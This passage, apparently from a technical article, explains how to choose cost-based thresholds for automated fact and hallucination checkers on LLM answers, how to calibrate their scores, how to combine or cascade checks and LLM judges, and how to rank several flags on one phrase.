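| Use | False flag | Miss | Flag when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor checks a draft | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| A bank checks facts for a loan | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| Software deletes the claim with no human check | 20 | 10 | 67% |

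The right threshold depends on the subject of the answer and on what happens after the flag. If flagged text is removed automatically, a false flag does serious harm because it deletes sound content and nobody notices.

A correct flag isn't free either, since someone has to read it and fix the error. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting an irregular heartbeat, gives the full formula with a cost for each of the four outcomes:

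threshold = (*F* − *A*) / ((*F* − *A*) + (*M* − *C*))

*A* is the cost of rightly accepting a claim and *C* is the cost of a correct flag. If a false flag takes 2 minutes, a correct flag 5, a miss 10 and a rightly accepted claim none, the threshold is 2/(2 + (10 − 5)), or 29%. It would be 17% if a correct flag also took no time. In the paper's case, the threshold fell from 38% to 22% as the assumed chance of a stroke rose from 2.5% to 5.5%.

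Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. For example, a well-known dataset on bank loans sets the cost of refusing a bad customer at 0 and of refusing a good one at 1. But the bank lends nothing in either case, so it has the same amount of cash. The profit from a good customer should instead be counted as a benefit of approving the loan. In a checker, the equivalent mistake would be to count the harm of an uncorrected error twice, as a cost of missing the error and as a saving from catching it.

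### Scores that aren't probabilities

The formula works only if about 20% of the claims that score 0.2 are wrong, and likewise for other scores. A checker can rank claims well without meeting this condition. In *HalluScan* (2026), a method with one of the better AUROC values gave most answers scores between 0.05 and 0.20, yet 39% to 69% of those answers contained hallucinations. With a threshold of 0.3, it would have missed nearly all of the answers with hallucinations.

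LLM judges tend to be overconfident. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. The dedicated decision models were less overconfident, but the degree of overconfidence depended more on the dataset than on the model, so a confidence score that is accurate on news summaries may not be accurate on company records.

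Even a good probability becomes wrong when errors become rarer. Elkan gives a correction, which is easiest to apply to the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*):

new odds = old odds × (new odds of an error in general) / (old odds of an error in general)

Suppose a score of 0.6 correctly meant a 60% chance of error when 30% of claims were wrong, but now only 5% are wrong. The old odds for that score were 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The overall odds of an error have fallen from 0.3/0.7 to 0.05/0.95, so the new odds for the score are 1.5 × 0.053/0.429, or about 0.18, which is a probability of 16%. A claim with this score used to be above the editor's 17% threshold for flagging and is now just below it. The correction assumes that the errors are of the same kind as before, only fewer.

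If the scores are hard to trust, a team can choose the threshold directly from its audit. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 audited claims contain 50 errors, each false flag wastes 2 minutes, and three thresholds give these results.

| Threshold | Errors caught | False flags | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 150 | 400 | 600 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 | 260 | 660 |
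| High | 15 | 5 | 360 | 1,060 |

The middle threshold is best when a miss wastes 10 minutes, and the low one is best when a miss wastes 30. This method needs only a ranking and enough labelled claims, not probabilities. The team should confirm the chosen threshold on a separate set of claims.

We can estimate a threshold for automatic rewriting from the cardiology audit. Rewriting fixed 38 of the 59 real errors (64%) and introduced errors into 15 of the 101 distinct claims that were falsely flagged (15%). It therefore removes more errors than it creates when the checker's precision is above 0.15/(0.15 + 0.64), or 19%. Precision by distinct claims was 37%, so rewriting did more good than harm on this measure, if a new error is as bad as an old one. But a doctor might reasonably object more to a new error, and the calculation ignores the 28 sound or defensible claims that rewriting needlessly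 weakened.

### Combining the checks

Running all four checks on every claim raises the chance of a false flag. If each check has a false-flag rate of 2% and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 7.8% of sound claims. They also flag at least one claim in about 80% of answers that contain 20 sound claims. A team that sets each threshold separately could underestimate these combined rates.

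Requiring two checks to agree would reduce this only if both test for the same kind of error. Brightwater has no date problem, so the date check will never confirm the entity flag, and requiring both to agree would discard a correct flag. Agreement is useful between two judges of the same claim, or between repeated runs of one judge.

The cardiology results suggest how much requiring agreement can help. Claims that the checker flagged with all four search set-ups were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for those flagged with only one. Requiring at least three set-ups gave a precision of 51% and kept 64% of the 59 errors. A second judge did better. Keeping only the flags that GPT-5.4 agreed with would have left 383, of which 234 were right. Precision would have risen from 47% to 61%, but 50 of the 284 correct flags would have been lost. The second judge also adds little computation,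 because it only has to read claims that already have a flag.

Another arrangement sends only the uncertain cases to the next checker. Kim and colleagues first ran a program that compares references with publication databases, then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the entries that the program couldn't settle. The pair caught 99.0% of bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of valid ones. Sonnet alone caught 91.6% and wrongly flagged 16.1%. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat the result as an upper limit.

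Liu and colleagues did something similar using only judges. On RAGTruth, they used Perplexity Decider for most answers and passed the ones it was least confident about to Jev. Balanced accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.6%, while a majority vote among three judges did worse than Perplexity Decider alone. In a majority vote, two weaker judges can overrule a better one. The gain didn't extend to contradictions within an answer, where using a single judge throughout worked best.

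The order suggested earlier for names, a low-compute search followed by an LLM judge, also suits quotations and dates. A second judge can then check whatever the first one flags before an editor sees it.

### When one phrase gets several flags

Two flags on one phrase often describe a single mistake, and an editor needs to know what to change. The following order is based on judgement about what helps the editor most, not on experiments.

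| Phrase | Flags raised | Show first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Under Ines Okafor its 365 staff", in 2025 | Time smear, contradicted fact | Time smear | It shows that the dates are the problem |
| "Brightwater Foods owns Harlow" | Contradicted fact, unbound entity | Contradicted fact | Finding a document about Brightwater Foods wouldn't change who owns Harlow |
| "According to the ministry, milk volume rose 8%" | Contradicted fact, unsupported attribution | Contradicted fact | Correcting the credit would leave a false figure |
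| "According to the ministry, milk volume fell 8%" | Unsupported attribution, unbound entity | Unsupported attribution | The figure can stay |

The resulting order is time smear, contradicted fact, unsupported attribution, then unbound entity. Kim and colleagues needed a similar rule for fabricated references. Of the 72 real examples they analysed, 79% fitted a single category. They put each of the rest in whichever matching category takes a person the most effort to verify.

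A flag should enter this ranking only if it passes its own threshold. Otherwise a doubtful contradiction could hide a near-certain unbound entity. When two flags point to separate mistakes, as with the ministry and the false rise in milk volume, the editor should see both, in ranked order.

The checker should also log the flags it didn't show. If the log contained only the top flag for each phrase, an audit of the unbound-entity check would leave out every name that also triggered another flag, and the check's measured precision would change whenever someone adjusted the ranking.
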